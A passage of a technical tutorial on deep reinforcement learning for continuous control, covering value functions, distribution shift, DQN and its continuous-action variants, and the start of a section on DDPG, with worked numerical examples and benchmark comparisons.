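# Deep Q-networks, actor-critic methods and PPO for continuous control, and how they fail under distribution shift

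## The control problem, the learning terms and the kinds of distribution shift

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and reward, without being given the right answers. The network tries an action, a program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the network so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a widely used software interface for such experiments, links the field's rise to the deep Q-network of 2013 and names Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 among the games in which later systems matched or beat human players.

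In continuous control, actions are real numbers, such as the torque on a knee joint or the force on a cart. A controller for a robot leg can choose any torque within a range, many times a second, rather than picking one move from a list as a game-playing network does. The leg's position and speed also vary smoothly. Engineers usually train these controllers in a simulator and then run them on a machine, or in conditions, that the simulator matched only roughly. A controller that scored well in training can fail there, and explaining why requires a precise account of what it learned from and what has since changed.

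### A plant with one number

Control engineers use the word plant for whatever they want to control. A very small one already has most of the difficulties:

x' = 1.1x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Here x is the plant's position, u is the push that the controller applies, and x' is the position one step later. The aim is to keep x near 0. Without a push, the plant moves 10% further from 0 at every step, so from x = 1 it passes 10 on the 25th step. At x = 10 the strongest push gives 11 − 1 = 10, which only holds the plant where it is, and beyond 10 no push can stop it from moving further away. When x is within about 0.91 of 0, one push of the right size brings it exactly to 0.

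The *state* is everything about the plant that affects its future, here x alone. The *observation* is what the controller receives, such as a sensor reading of x, and it can differ from the state. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a controller must steer a point to a target. For each episode, the simulator randomly picks a new mapping from the controls to the two directions of movement. No single observation contains that mapping, so a controller without memory cannot solve the task.

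The *action* is u. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. For this plant we can use r = −(x')², whose best value is zero and whose other values are all negative. A *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. One example is u = −0.6x, cut off at ±1. Since 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, this policy halves the distance to 0 at each step unless the cut-off applies. A neural-network policy also maps observations to actions, but it has thousands of adjustable parameters instead of the single number 0.6. Some policies output one action, while others output a probability distribution from which the program draws the action.

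An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stop, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. From x = 1 the halving policy earns −0.25, −0.0625 and so on, which adds up to −0.333 over a long episode. Learning algorithms mostly work with the *discounted return*, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the same run comes to −0.323, and a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of one earned now. With γ = 0.99, the weight takes a hundred steps to fall that far. As Tassa and colleagues note, γ = e^(−h/τ), where h is the length of a step and τ is a time constant, both in seconds. Halving the step without changing γ therefore halves the policy's planning horizon in seconds.

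### Values and the Bellman equation

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected discounted return from that state when the policy chooses every action. For the halving policy, V(x) = −0.323x² wherever the cut-off has no effect, so V(1) = −0.323. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s, whatever the policy would have chosen, and following the policy afterwards. On the plant, action u moves the state from x to x' and earns −(x')², and the policy chooses every action from x' onwards, so Q(x, u) = −(x')² + 0.9·V(x').

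The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). At x = 1:

| Action u | Next position x' | Q-value | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.013 | +0.310 |
| −0.6 (the policy's own) | 0.5 | −0.323 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.1 | −1.561 | −1.239 |

A positive advantage means that an action is better than what the policy does on average in that state, so moving the policy towards u = −1 at this state would improve it. Every method for training an actor uses some version of this signal.

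Values at neighbouring moments constrain each other. The worth of an action now equals the reward it earns plus the discounted worth of whatever the policy does next. That is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ·Q(s', a') ], where the policy chooses a' in state s'.

E is the average over random outcomes. For the plant, Q(1, −0.6) = −0.25 + 0.9 × (−0.081) = −0.323, as expected. For the best possible policy, the equation is Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ·max Q\*(s', a') ], with the maximum taken over all a'. This maximum is easy to find when there are only five actions to compare, but hard when a' can be any vector of torques.

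The plant is easy in one respect, because a controller that maximised only the next reward would still behave optimally: being closer to 0 now also means being closer later. This is not true of running robots, where a lunge that gains speed at one step may topple the robot at the next. Only a value estimate that includes later rewards can penalise such a lunge.

### Learning from data that the policy itself produces

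The learner does not know the number 1.1 and must estimate Q from transitions, which are records of the form (x, u, r, x'). *Bootstrapping* means training the estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Suppose an untrained critic, the network that estimates values, outputs 0 everywhere, and the plant produces a transition from 1 to 0.5 with reward −0.25. The target is −0.25 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.25, which is still too high, but closer to the correct value than 0 is. Once the critic has learned that the next step from 0.5 has reward −0.0625, the target for x = 1 becomes −0.25 + 0.9 × (−0.0625) ≈ −0.306, and further updates bring it towards −0.323. Errors in the critic's estimates also enter the target. If the critic wrongly estimates the next Q-value as +1, the target is +0.65, even though the task has no positive rewards.

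The target must distinguish between two ways an episode can end, which causes trouble in practice. If a robot falls and the episode truly ends, there is no future reward, so the γ·Q term should be 0. If the episode stops only because time ran out, the target should keep the γ·Q term, because the task is treated as continuing. Tassa and colleagues' environments return a discount of 0 or 1 at the last step to distinguish the two cases.

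An *on-policy* method learns only from data that the current policy collected. An *off-policy* method also uses data from older versions of the policy or from other controllers, which it keeps in a replay buffer. It can reuse old transitions because the plant responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. For example, the push −0.6 from x = 1 leads to 0.5 under any policy. Only a' in the Bellman target depends on the policy, and the learner can recompute it with the current one. The sum of rewards along a whole episode depends on the policy that ran the episode, so it becomes outdated as soon as training changes the policy.

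Either way the learner shapes its own training data, unlike a network trained to label a fixed set of photographs. If the untrained policy starts at x = 0 and pushes at random, uniformly between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of the position is about 3 after ten steps and above 8 after twenty, by which time many runs are past the point of no return. The early data therefore include many large positions. The halving policy, started anywhere between −1 and 1, never leaves that interval. At this stage an on-policy learner gets no information about x = 3, and an off-policy learner has only what remains in its buffer. The networks' outputs at x = 3 then come from extrapolation or from what they learned earlier, and the return does not reflect them.

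### What the benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons use simulated robots in MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and released its code in 2022, according to *MuJoCo*, a documentation page from Farama, the foundation that maintains the Gymnasium software. In papers, "MuJoCo" often means only a handful of locomotion tasks that came out with the OpenAI Gym package in 2016 and are still available in Gymnasium.

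HalfCheetah is a typical continuous-control task. In Farama's *Half Cheetah* specification, the policy applies six torques, each between −1 and 1, to a flat two-legged robot 20 times per simulated second for 1,000 steps. It observes 17 joint positions and velocities, but not how far the robot has run. The reward at each step is forward speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A return of 10,000 therefore means an average speed a little above 10 metres per second.

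Return scales differ between tasks, so raw returns can't be compared across them. *RN-D* (2026), a paper on on-policy learning, lists reference returns for a random policy and for TD3, a standard off-policy actor-critic method. The random policy gets −289 on HalfCheetah and 19 on the one-legged Hopper, while TD3 gets 10,574 and 3,226. If returns are rescaled so that the random policy scores 0 and TD3 scores 1, a return of 5,000 on HalfCheetah becomes 0.49 and a return of 3,000 on Hopper becomes 0.93. The upper reference varies between papers. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) also uses TD3, but *FlashSAC* (2026) uses the later method TD7 after 5 million training steps, so the same normalised score represents different performance in the two papers.

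The DeepMind Control Suite was designed to score every task on the same scale. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced it as a set of tasks with a common structure and easily interpreted rewards, covering the Gym robots and many more. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and an evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. Tassa and colleagues say that a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach and that anything below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. For the suite's cheetah, the reward per step is a tenth of its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 1 at 10 metres per second. Running at a steady 8 metres per second for 1,000 steps therefore scores 800 in the suite, compared with 8,000 minus a torque penalty in Gymnasium. *V-Simba* (2026) lists tasks ranging from 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension to 223 state dimensions and 38 action dimensions, but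 leaves out the easy group because it is no longer difficult enough.

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a method can optimise, but weak evidence of how it would perform on a real machine. Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* states that the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic, and that TD3 and SAC (another off-policy actor-critic method) can solve even the most complex of these tasks. It also lists faults that version 5 fixed, including a robot whose feet had different friction and a contact-force penalty that had always been zero, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Tassa and colleagues add that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities in simulated physics. The most important limitation is that the usual benchmark score comes from the nominal condition, the settings in which the policy trained.

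### Five places where a shift can enter

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several things: different trajectories, different visited states, different datasets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from how one step of interaction comes about. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action and r for the reward, the probability of a step factorises as

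p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s' | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s').

At the start of an episode, p(s) is the initial-state distribution; later states come from the previous transition. A distribution shift occurs when, for the same policy parameters, at least one of the five generating rules changes in situations that arise. The simple examples here show a change in each rule on the plant, using the halving policy u = −0.6x.

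| Part that changes | Instance on the plant | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | Training starts between −1 and 1, use starts at 5 | This formula still recovers; a network that never met x = 5 may not |
| Observation mechanism | The sensor reads 0.2 too high | x settles at −0.24 instead of 0 |
| Policy implementation | The onboard chip rounds u to −1, 0 or 1 | No push within 0.83 of zero, so x drifts out, gets a full push back and drifts again |
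| Transition dynamics | The factor 1.1 becomes 1.3 | x shrinks by 30% a step instead of half, and the point of no return moves from 10 to 3.3 |
| Reward mechanism | The operator now wants x near 1, so r = −(x' − 1)² | The policy behaves exactly as before, and each step spent at 0 costs 1 |

Some cases are near the boundary between two kinds of shift. Wibowo and colleagues class changes in numerical precision, quantisation (coarser rounding of numbers), pruning (deleting network connections) and hardware as policy implementation, as long as they alter the policy's output action. Noise that enters after the policy has acted belongs to the transition dynamics, because *a* denotes the action before the noise. The same rounding is therefore policy implementation inside the controller and dynamics inside the motor driver. The label also depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues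 treat the colour of a static background as part of the initial state and a moved camera as a change of observation, but someone who left the background out of the state would classify a repainted wall differently. The label is only as clear as the description of the state, though I would not call that a defect.

Observations alone may not reveal a shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent that used to start on the left with probability 0.7 now starts there with probability 0.3, but a fault has also mirrored its camera, so the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. The fault can be detected only when the agent moves. On the plant, a sensor with its sign reversed turns the halving policy into x' = 1.7x, and the fault is obvious within a few steps.

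### Shifts before use, shifts during learning, and neither

The same change can happen at different times. If a policy trains with the factor 1.1 and then runs, without further training, on a machine whose factor is 1.3, the change happens between training and use. The literature treats this as a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, where the concern is how much return the policy loses immediately. If the factor rises gradually from 1.1 to 1.3 while the learner is still updating, the setting is non-stationary, and how quickly performance recovers also matters. Both can occur together, as when a policy moves to a different machine that then continues to wear. Wibowo and colleagues found in their experiments that the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and they ask anyone claiming robustness to state both the part and the timing.

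An ordinary policy update causes a change that resembles a shift but isn't one under their definition. When training replaces random pushes with the halving policy, the visited positions contract from a wide spread to a narrow band, but the plant, the sensor and the reward stay the same. The same holds for offline learning, where a policy trains on a fixed log from some other controller and may then choose actions that the log barely covers. Many papers also call this mismatch distribution shift, and it does damage because the critic must estimate the value of actions for which it has little or no data.

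Fresh data from the current policy can close a gap in coverage, but no amount of data from a simulator with the wrong factor can correct that factor. To tell the cases apart, an engineer can freeze one policy's parameters and run it under both the old and new conditions. If the full record of states, observations, actions and rewards has the same distribution in both, only the learner has changed.

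## Training a deep Q-network and using it for continuous actions

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the values of the best possible policy without training a separate actor. The network takes in an observation and outputs one Q-value for each action, and the policy is to choose the action with the largest Q-value. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and a fuller one in *Nature* in 2015. The 2015 version learned from screen pixels and the game score, with the same architecture and hyperparameters for every game. It outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

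The methods that extend DQN from joystick moves to continuous actions all keep its training loop.

### The training loop

Training uses two copies of the network. The online network, with parameters θ, chooses actions and learns. The target network, with parameters θ⁻, starts as a copy and only supplies training targets. *On Automated Object Grasping for Intelligent Prosthetic Hands Using Machine Learning* reprints the 2015 algorithm, which repeats these steps:

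1. With probability ε, take a random action. Otherwise take the action with the largest Q(s, a; θ). This rule is called ε-greedy.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s', and store (s, a, r, s') in the replay buffer.
3. Draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
4. For each one, set the target y = r if the episode ended at s', and otherwise y = r + γ·max Q(s', a'; θ⁻), with the maximum over all a'.
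5. Change θ by one gradient step that reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))².
6. Every C steps, copy θ into θ⁻.

The replay buffer typically holds the last million transitions, and the agent samples from it uniformly at random, as *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. Random sampling matters because consecutive transitions are similar, so a network trained on them in order would fit the current part of the episode and do worse on everything else.

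The plant from the previous section, x' = 1.1x + u with reward −(x')², can serve as an example if the controller may only choose u = −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the buffer returns the transition from x = 1 with push −1, which led to x' = 0.1 and a reward of −0.01. At 0.1 the target network outputs −0.85, −0.05 and −1.30 for the three pushes. The largest is −0.05, so with γ = 0.9 the target is

y = −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.055.

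If the online network outputs −0.255 for this state and push, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. The gradient step raises the output towards the target of −0.055. It also changes the outputs for other states and pushes, because they depend on the same parameters. Every observation has an action with the largest output, so the agent always selects an action, even when the observation is unlike anything in the buffer.

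### Why the updates can diverge

A DQN computes its training labels from its own estimates, so the labels change as it learns, whereas in ordinary regression they are fixed. A two-state example shows how this can fail. State A leads to state B, B ends the episode, and every reward is 0, so both correct values are 0. The approximator has a single parameter w and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w.

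Suppose the training data contain only the step from A to B. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is positive, the target exceeds the estimate, so the update raises w, which also raises the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes w to w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w. After a hundred updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

Removing any one of bootstrapping, off-policy data or function approximation stops the growth. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return, 0, and w would shrink by 10% per update. With on-policy data, a visit to B, whose target is 0, would follow every visit to A. The update at B multiplies w by 0.6, so one update at each state multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65. Without function approximation, A and B would have separate table entries. Updating A's entry would not change B's, so A's would settle at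 0.9 times B's.

A DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, so it is not guaranteed to converge. In this example, the target network slows the growth of w but doesn't stop it. If θ⁻ changes only every hundred updates, w approaches 1.8 times its old value between copies, so a hundred updates multiply it by about 1.8 instead of 2,200. New data help more here, because a policy that keeps visiting B keeps correcting the estimate there. A learner with a fixed log of old data does not get that correction.

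### Overestimation and double DQN

The maximum in the target causes a different error, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a state has two actions whose true values are both 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one estimate is +1, so the maximum is +1. In the remaining case it is −1. The expected maximum is therefore (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although the true maximum is 0.

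More actions make this worse, since the expected maximum over n such actions is 1 − 2^(1−n), or 0.996 for nine. Bootstrapping also passes the error back to earlier states. An excess of 0.5 at the next state adds 0.45 to the target when γ = 0.9. If all later states have the same noise, the bias b satisfies b = 0.9 × (b + 0.5) and settles at 4.5. The damage comes from errors that differ between actions, because they can rank a bad action first. An equal bias for every action would leave the ranking unchanged.

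Earlier work had attributed overestimated action values to inflexible function approximators and noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found substantial overestimation in DQN on some Atari games, even though the network was flexible and the games were deterministic.

Their remedy separates the choice of an action from its score. In the two-action example, let one set of estimates choose the action and a second, independent set score it. Whichever action the first set favours, the second set scores it +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the expected score is 0, as it should be. Double DQN gets its two sets from networks that the algorithm already has:

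a\* = argmax Q(s', a'; θ), y = r + γ·Q(s', a\*; θ⁻).

Here argmax means the action that gives the maximum. Suppose that on the plant the target network wrongly outputs +0.20 for the push +1 at x' = 0.1, and its other outputs are unchanged. The ordinary DQN target becomes −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = +0.17, which is impossible in a task without positive rewards. If the online network still ranks the push 0 first, the double DQN target remains −0.055.

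However, the target network is an old copy of the online network, so the two share many of their errors. If the second estimate in the example repeats the first with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a fresh draw, the expected score is 0.4 instead of 0. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes double DQN as only a partial remedy.

### What the maximum costs when actions are real numbers

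DQN maximises the Q-value over actions both to choose an action and to compute each target. If the action u can be any number between −1 and 1, the network can't output a separate Q-value for every action. It could instead take the action as an extra input and output one Q-value, but then finding each maximum means optimising a nonlinear function that may have several local maxima. A million updates with batches of 256 transitions would require solving 256 million such problems for the targets alone.

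The simplest way round this is to limit each motor to a grid of values. Nine evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 leave gaps of 0.25, which is fine enough for many motors. But the network needs an output for each combination of values, so a robot with six motors needs 9⁶ = 531,441 outputs. If the last hidden layer has 512 units, the output layer alone has 272 million weights, and the agent must gather experience about all these combinations. A coarser grid helps only when there are few motors. With three values per motor, six motors give 729 combinations, but 38 motors give more than 10¹⁸.

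### One set of outputs per motor

Decoupled Q-networks (DecQN) avoid the combinations by giving each motor its own Q-values and averaging them. For M motors,

Q(s, a) = (1/M) · [Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Q_M(s, a_M)].

An average is largest when each term is largest, so each motor can choose its own best bin without regard to the others. The target becomes

y = r + γ · (1/M) · [max Q₁(s', a₁') + … + max Q_M(s', a_M')].

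For six motors with nine bins each, the network now needs 54 outputs instead of 531,441. The outputs share all the earlier layers, and each Qⱼ depends on the robot's full state, not only on the state of joint j.

Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, tested this with three bins per motor: full force in either direction, or no force. They added double Q-learning, returns summed over several steps, and a replay buffer that sampled transitions with large errors more often. Over 10 seeds, with one set of hyperparameters for all tasks, DecQN was competitive with D4PG and DMPO, two strong actor-critic methods of the time, on DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks. These included controlling a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions and a simulated dog with 38. An ordinary DQN with the same three bins did about as well on small robots but ran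 out of memory on large ones. DecQN also worked with 21 bins per motor.

Surprisingly, such a crude set of forces is enough. Optimal control theory partly explains why, since the fastest way to reach a goal often uses full force throughout. A full-force controller suits benchmarks that reward speed, but it may not suit a machine whose gears wear out under constant reversals, and the benchmark score reflects that wear only if the reward penalizes it. On a simulated four-legged robot, Seyde and colleagues used 31 bins per joint to set target positions for a lower-level controller. The robot tracked commanded paths about as well as it did with PPO, the on-policy method usually used for this task.

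### What decoupling loses

A sum of separate terms cannot represent every task. Suppose two actuators earn a reward of 1 if both push the same way and 0 otherwise:

| | Second pushes left | Second pushes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pushes left | 1 | 0 |
| First pushes right | 0 | 1 |

If each entry in a two-by-two table is the sum of a row term and a column term, the two diagonal entries add up to the same number as the other two. Here the diagonal entries add up to 2 and the other two add up to 0. If the data contain all four combinations equally often, the least-squares fit is 0.5 everywhere. Each actuator's two actions are then tied, and if each actuator breaks the tie at random, they push in opposite directions half the time. A joint table with four outputs could represent all four values exactly.

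The learned values depend on the data as well as the formula. Suppose the tie breaks towards the right for both actuators, and exploration with ε = 0.5 makes each of them push right three times out of four. The best fit now gives 0.875 to both pushing right, 0.375 to a mismatch and −0.125 to both pushing left. The value for both pushing left is badly wrong, since its true value is also 1, but the highest value still belongs to a correct choice. Seyde and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-step game from earlier work on teams of agents. DecQN learned wrong values when all actions were random, but accurate values near the best policy when half the actions were random.

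A harsher version of the matching task penalises opposite pushes. When the penalty was high, DecQN did not reliably solve the one-step game. It did solve a 1,000-step version in which the pushes accelerated a point along two axes. In that version, the network observes the point's velocity, which provides a common cue for coordinating the two actuators. A variation with a safe second-best pair of actions was harder, and DecQN often converged on the safe pair. Updates that favour optimistic estimates fixed this, but they can hinder learning in tasks where the agent has to explore many states.

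Seyde and colleagues conclude that their benchmark tasks need coordination over time rather than within a single action. The scores fit this conclusion, but it also means that they are poor evidence about a gripper whose two fingers must close at the same time, unless something in the observation favors the same action for both fingers.

### Grids that change during training

Growing Q-Networks (GQN), a successor to DecQN, start with a coarse grid of two bins per dimension, which makes early exploration easy. When the return stops improving, they move to three, five and then nine bins to allow precise control. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) tried to add bins only where they would help. SGQN starts with three of nine bins, the two ends and the centre. Every 300 episodes it adds neighbours of each bin whose average Q-value exceeds 0.85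 times the best bin's, and every 50 episodes it may remove bins with low averages.

SGQN had the highest mean return on four of eight Control Suite tasks with 2 to 12 action dimensions. Each run lasted a million steps, and there were usually seven seeds per task. SGQN reached 788 on Cheetah Run, compared with 603 for GQN, and 924 on the 12-dimensional Quadruped Walk, compared with GQN's 739. It was within 1.1% of the best method on three other tasks. On Walker Run it finished 3.4% behind Bang-Bang MPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only full force in either direction.

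The selective grid was not the reason, because growth activated every candidate bin in every run. The grid went from three bins to seven to nine on the same schedule whatever the task. The averages within a dimension typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%, so nearly all of them cleared the 0.85 threshold. The choice of action can still matter, because a bin can be the best in one state and the worst in another, and averaging over states hides that difference.

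Nooranbakht and colleagues then changed one component at a time, with five seeds per variant. The table gives mean returns, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Variant | Fish Swim | Hopper Hop | Quadruped Walk | Walker Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SGQN | 718 (13) | 254 (12) | 927 (10) | 713 (15) |
| No removal of bins | 726 (12) | 255 (12) | 928 (8) | 710 (16) |
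| Growth everywhere | 718 (13) | 254 (12) | 926 (11) | 713 (15) |
| All nine bins from the start | 722 (14) | 252 (32) | 818 (132) | 684 (49) |
| Softmax instead of ε-greedy | 508 (19) | 0 (0) | 250 (44) | 547 (21) |

Starting with all nine bins lowered two of the means because some seeds failed, while the others did about as well as before. The largest drop came from replacing ε-greedy with a softmax rule, which picks actions with higher Q-values more often. When Q-values are that close together, softmax chooses almost uniformly at random unless its temperature is very low. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune the temperature separately, so the last row shows a bad combination of settings rather than a flaw in softmax itself.

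None of this explains why SGQN beat GQN, which also starts coarse and uses ε-greedy. SGQN made one gradient update per environment step, while GQN and DecQN made one every eight steps. That difference could account for much of the gap, but nobody ran GQN at the higher rate. The comparison with DecQN is even weaker, because the baseline wasn't tuned and scored 172 on Cheetah Run and 1 on Hopper Hop, which is hard to reconcile with the strong results Seyde and colleagues had reported for the method. These problems make the ranking less informative than the ablations.

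### A Q-function with one peak

Normalised advantage functions (NAF), a method from 2016, keep the action continuous and restrict the shape of the Q-function instead:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ · (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s)).

The network outputs the vector μ(s), the number V(s) and the matrix P(s). P(s) is built so that the subtracted term is positive for every action other than μ(s). The best action is therefore μ(s), with value V(s), and no search is needed to find it. P(s) also sets how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from μ(s) in each direction. Its off-diagonal entries can make the effect of one motor's command on the value depend on another motor's command, which DecQN's separate terms cannot do.

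This shape is exactly right for the plant. For the halving policy of the previous section, and as long as the limit on the push has no effect, Q(x, u) = −1.29 × (1.1x + u)². This has its only peak at u = −1.1x, the push that brings the plant to 0 in one step. But a quadratic can't represent two good actions with a bad one between them, such as steering left or right around an obstacle when going straight would hit it. If it is trained on data from both sides, it may place its peak in the middle, at the obstacle. The matching task has the same structure, with good actions in two opposite corners.

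### Searching for the maximum by sampling

QT-Opt, a 2018 system for robotic grasping, leaves the Q-function unrestricted and searches for its maximum with the cross-entropy method. The search draws a set of candidate actions from a normal distribution, computes their Q-values and keeps the best few. It then fits a new normal distribution to those, draws again, and after a few rounds returns the best candidate. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, cites QT-Opt as a success without an actor network. According to the paper, direct search also avoids the risk of unstable actor training and lets the engineer add other objectives when choosing an action, such as a penalty on abrupt changes.

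This search takes a lot of computation. With 64 candidates in each of two rounds, finding one maximum takes 128 evaluations of the network, and a batch of 256 targets takes 32,768. Candidates also become sparser as the number of action dimensions grows. If actions range from −1 to 1, a uniformly drawn candidate has about a 10% chance of lying within 0.1 of the best action in one dimension, but a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in all six dimensions. The repeated refitting helps, but it can converge on a local maximum. A more thorough search also doesn't protect against a bad critic, because it more reliably finds actions whose values the critic overestimates.

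### Wire-fitting and Q3C

Wire-fitting, an idea from 1993, allows several peaks and still makes the maximum easy to find. For each state the network outputs N control points, each of which is an action âᵢ(s) with a value Q̂ᵢ(s). The Q-value of any other action is a weighted average of these values:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Q̂ᵢ(s) / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − âᵢ(s)|² + cᵢ · (Q̂max(s) − Q̂ᵢ(s)) ).

Q̂max is the largest of the N values, and cᵢ controls the smoothing. Suppose the control points −1, 0 and 1 have the values 2, 5 and 3, and every cᵢ is 0.1. At a = 0.5 the weights are 0.39, 4 and 2.22, which gives Q = 4.15. Q is an average with positive weights, so it can't exceed the largest value, 5. As a approaches the control point with that value, both terms in the denominator of its weight go to zero, so the weight grows without limit and Q approaches 5. The maximum over all actions is therefore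 always at the control point with the largest value, and the program only has to compare N numbers to find it.

Earlier attempts to combine this formula with deep networks did poorly. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania et al., 2025) made it work with a method called Q3C. One network proposes the control-point actions and a second computes their values, so two identical actions can't receive different values. Only the points with the largest weights count towards the average. An extra loss term pushes the points apart, because they otherwise collect at the edges of the action range. Q3C also uses TD3's exploration noise, pair of critics and target smoothing. It used 20 points by default, 30 for the four-legged Ant and 70 for a robot hand with 26 action dimensions, so the number of points grows far more slowly than the number a grid would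 need.

The comparison used 10 seeds per method, and the table gives the mean final return and the standard deviation. RBF-DQN is another method without an actor. It builds the Q-function from bell-shaped bumps, usually about 100. In the tasks marked "Box", only actions inside certain spheres have an effect, which breaks the Q-function into separate peaks.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | RBF-DQN | Q3C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
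| Hopper | 3,113 ± 888 | 501 ± 241 | 2,189 ± 1,093 | 3,206 ± 407 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 ± 560 | 2,180 ± 1,035 | 782 ± 283 | 3,977 ± 880 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 3,532 ± 803 | 6,176 ± 3,045 | 9,469 ± 949 |
| Ant | 5,168 ± 673 | −18 ± 0.3 | 1,674 ± 965 | 3,698 ± 1,315 |
| InvertedPendulumBox | 783 ± 349 | 910 ± 120 | 862 ± 398 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HopperBox | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 462 ± 389 | 1,641 ± 797 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |
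| HalfCheetahBox | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,867 ± 1,488 | 2,238 ± 3,227 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |

On the four unrestricted tasks in the table, Q3C is well ahead of the other two methods without an actor. It is close to TD3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah but 28% below it on Ant. That gap is about three standard errors with 10 seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Korkmaz and colleagues say Q3C performs comparably to TD3 on every task except Ant, but it is also 17% below TD3 on Walker2d. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it looks real too.

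The restricted tasks were meant to favour a method that compares separate peaks in the critic's values, and Korkmaz and colleagues made the spheres of permitted actions smaller than in earlier work for two of them. TD3's actor follows the critic's gradient and can stop at a peak that is not the highest. Q3C clearly beats TD3 on HalfCheetahBox, but results on HopperBox vary too much between seeds to tell which is better. NAF, which models a single quadratic peak, has the highest mean on HalfCheetahBox, so one peak can be enough even when the permitted actions form separate regions.

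TD3 has trouble on the restricted tasks, but not every method with an actor does. In a separate timing test with five seeds, SAC, whose actor outputs a probability distribution, reached the target return on all three restricted tasks, though it took longer than Q3C. PPO reached it only on HalfCheetahBox, in one hour compared with four for Q3C. On the unrestricted Hopper and HalfCheetah, TD3 was the fastest of the four methods, taking 33 and 39 minutes compared with 58 and 62 for Q3C.

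Removing the loss term that pushes the control points apart lowered the return on HalfCheetah from 9,469 to 5,283, below the 7,546 of plain wire-fitting. The method can't use the highest peak unless a control point lies near it, so the network that proposes the points has to learn where to put them, much like an actor that suggests 20 actions instead of one.

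## Training a critic and an actor together: DDPG, TD3 and SAC

In an actor-critic method, the actor is a network that outputs a single action μ(s) for each state and is trained to increase the critic's value for that action. In the target, Q(s', μ(s')) replaces max Q(s', a'), so computing the target requires one pass through each network instead of a search over actions.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) combined this idea with DQN's replay buffer and target network in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, and called the result deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC), both from 2018, keep DDPG's structure but change how the critic and actor affect each other.

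### The deterministic policy gradient

Let φ stand for the actor's parameters. The value of a state is V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)). A change in φ alters V(s) in two ways, through the action taken now and through the actions at all later states. The chain rule gives

∇φ V(s) = ∇φ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) + γ · E[∇φ V(s')], with ∇a Q taken at a = μ(s).

The last term has the same form one step later, so it can be expanded again and again:

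∇φ V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇φ μ(sₜ) · ∇a Q(sₜ, a) ].

This is the deterministic policy gradient, which David Silver and colleagues derived in 2014. Computing it doesn't require a derivative of the plant, because the critic's slope with respect to the action, ∇a Q, already includes the action's effect on everything that follows.

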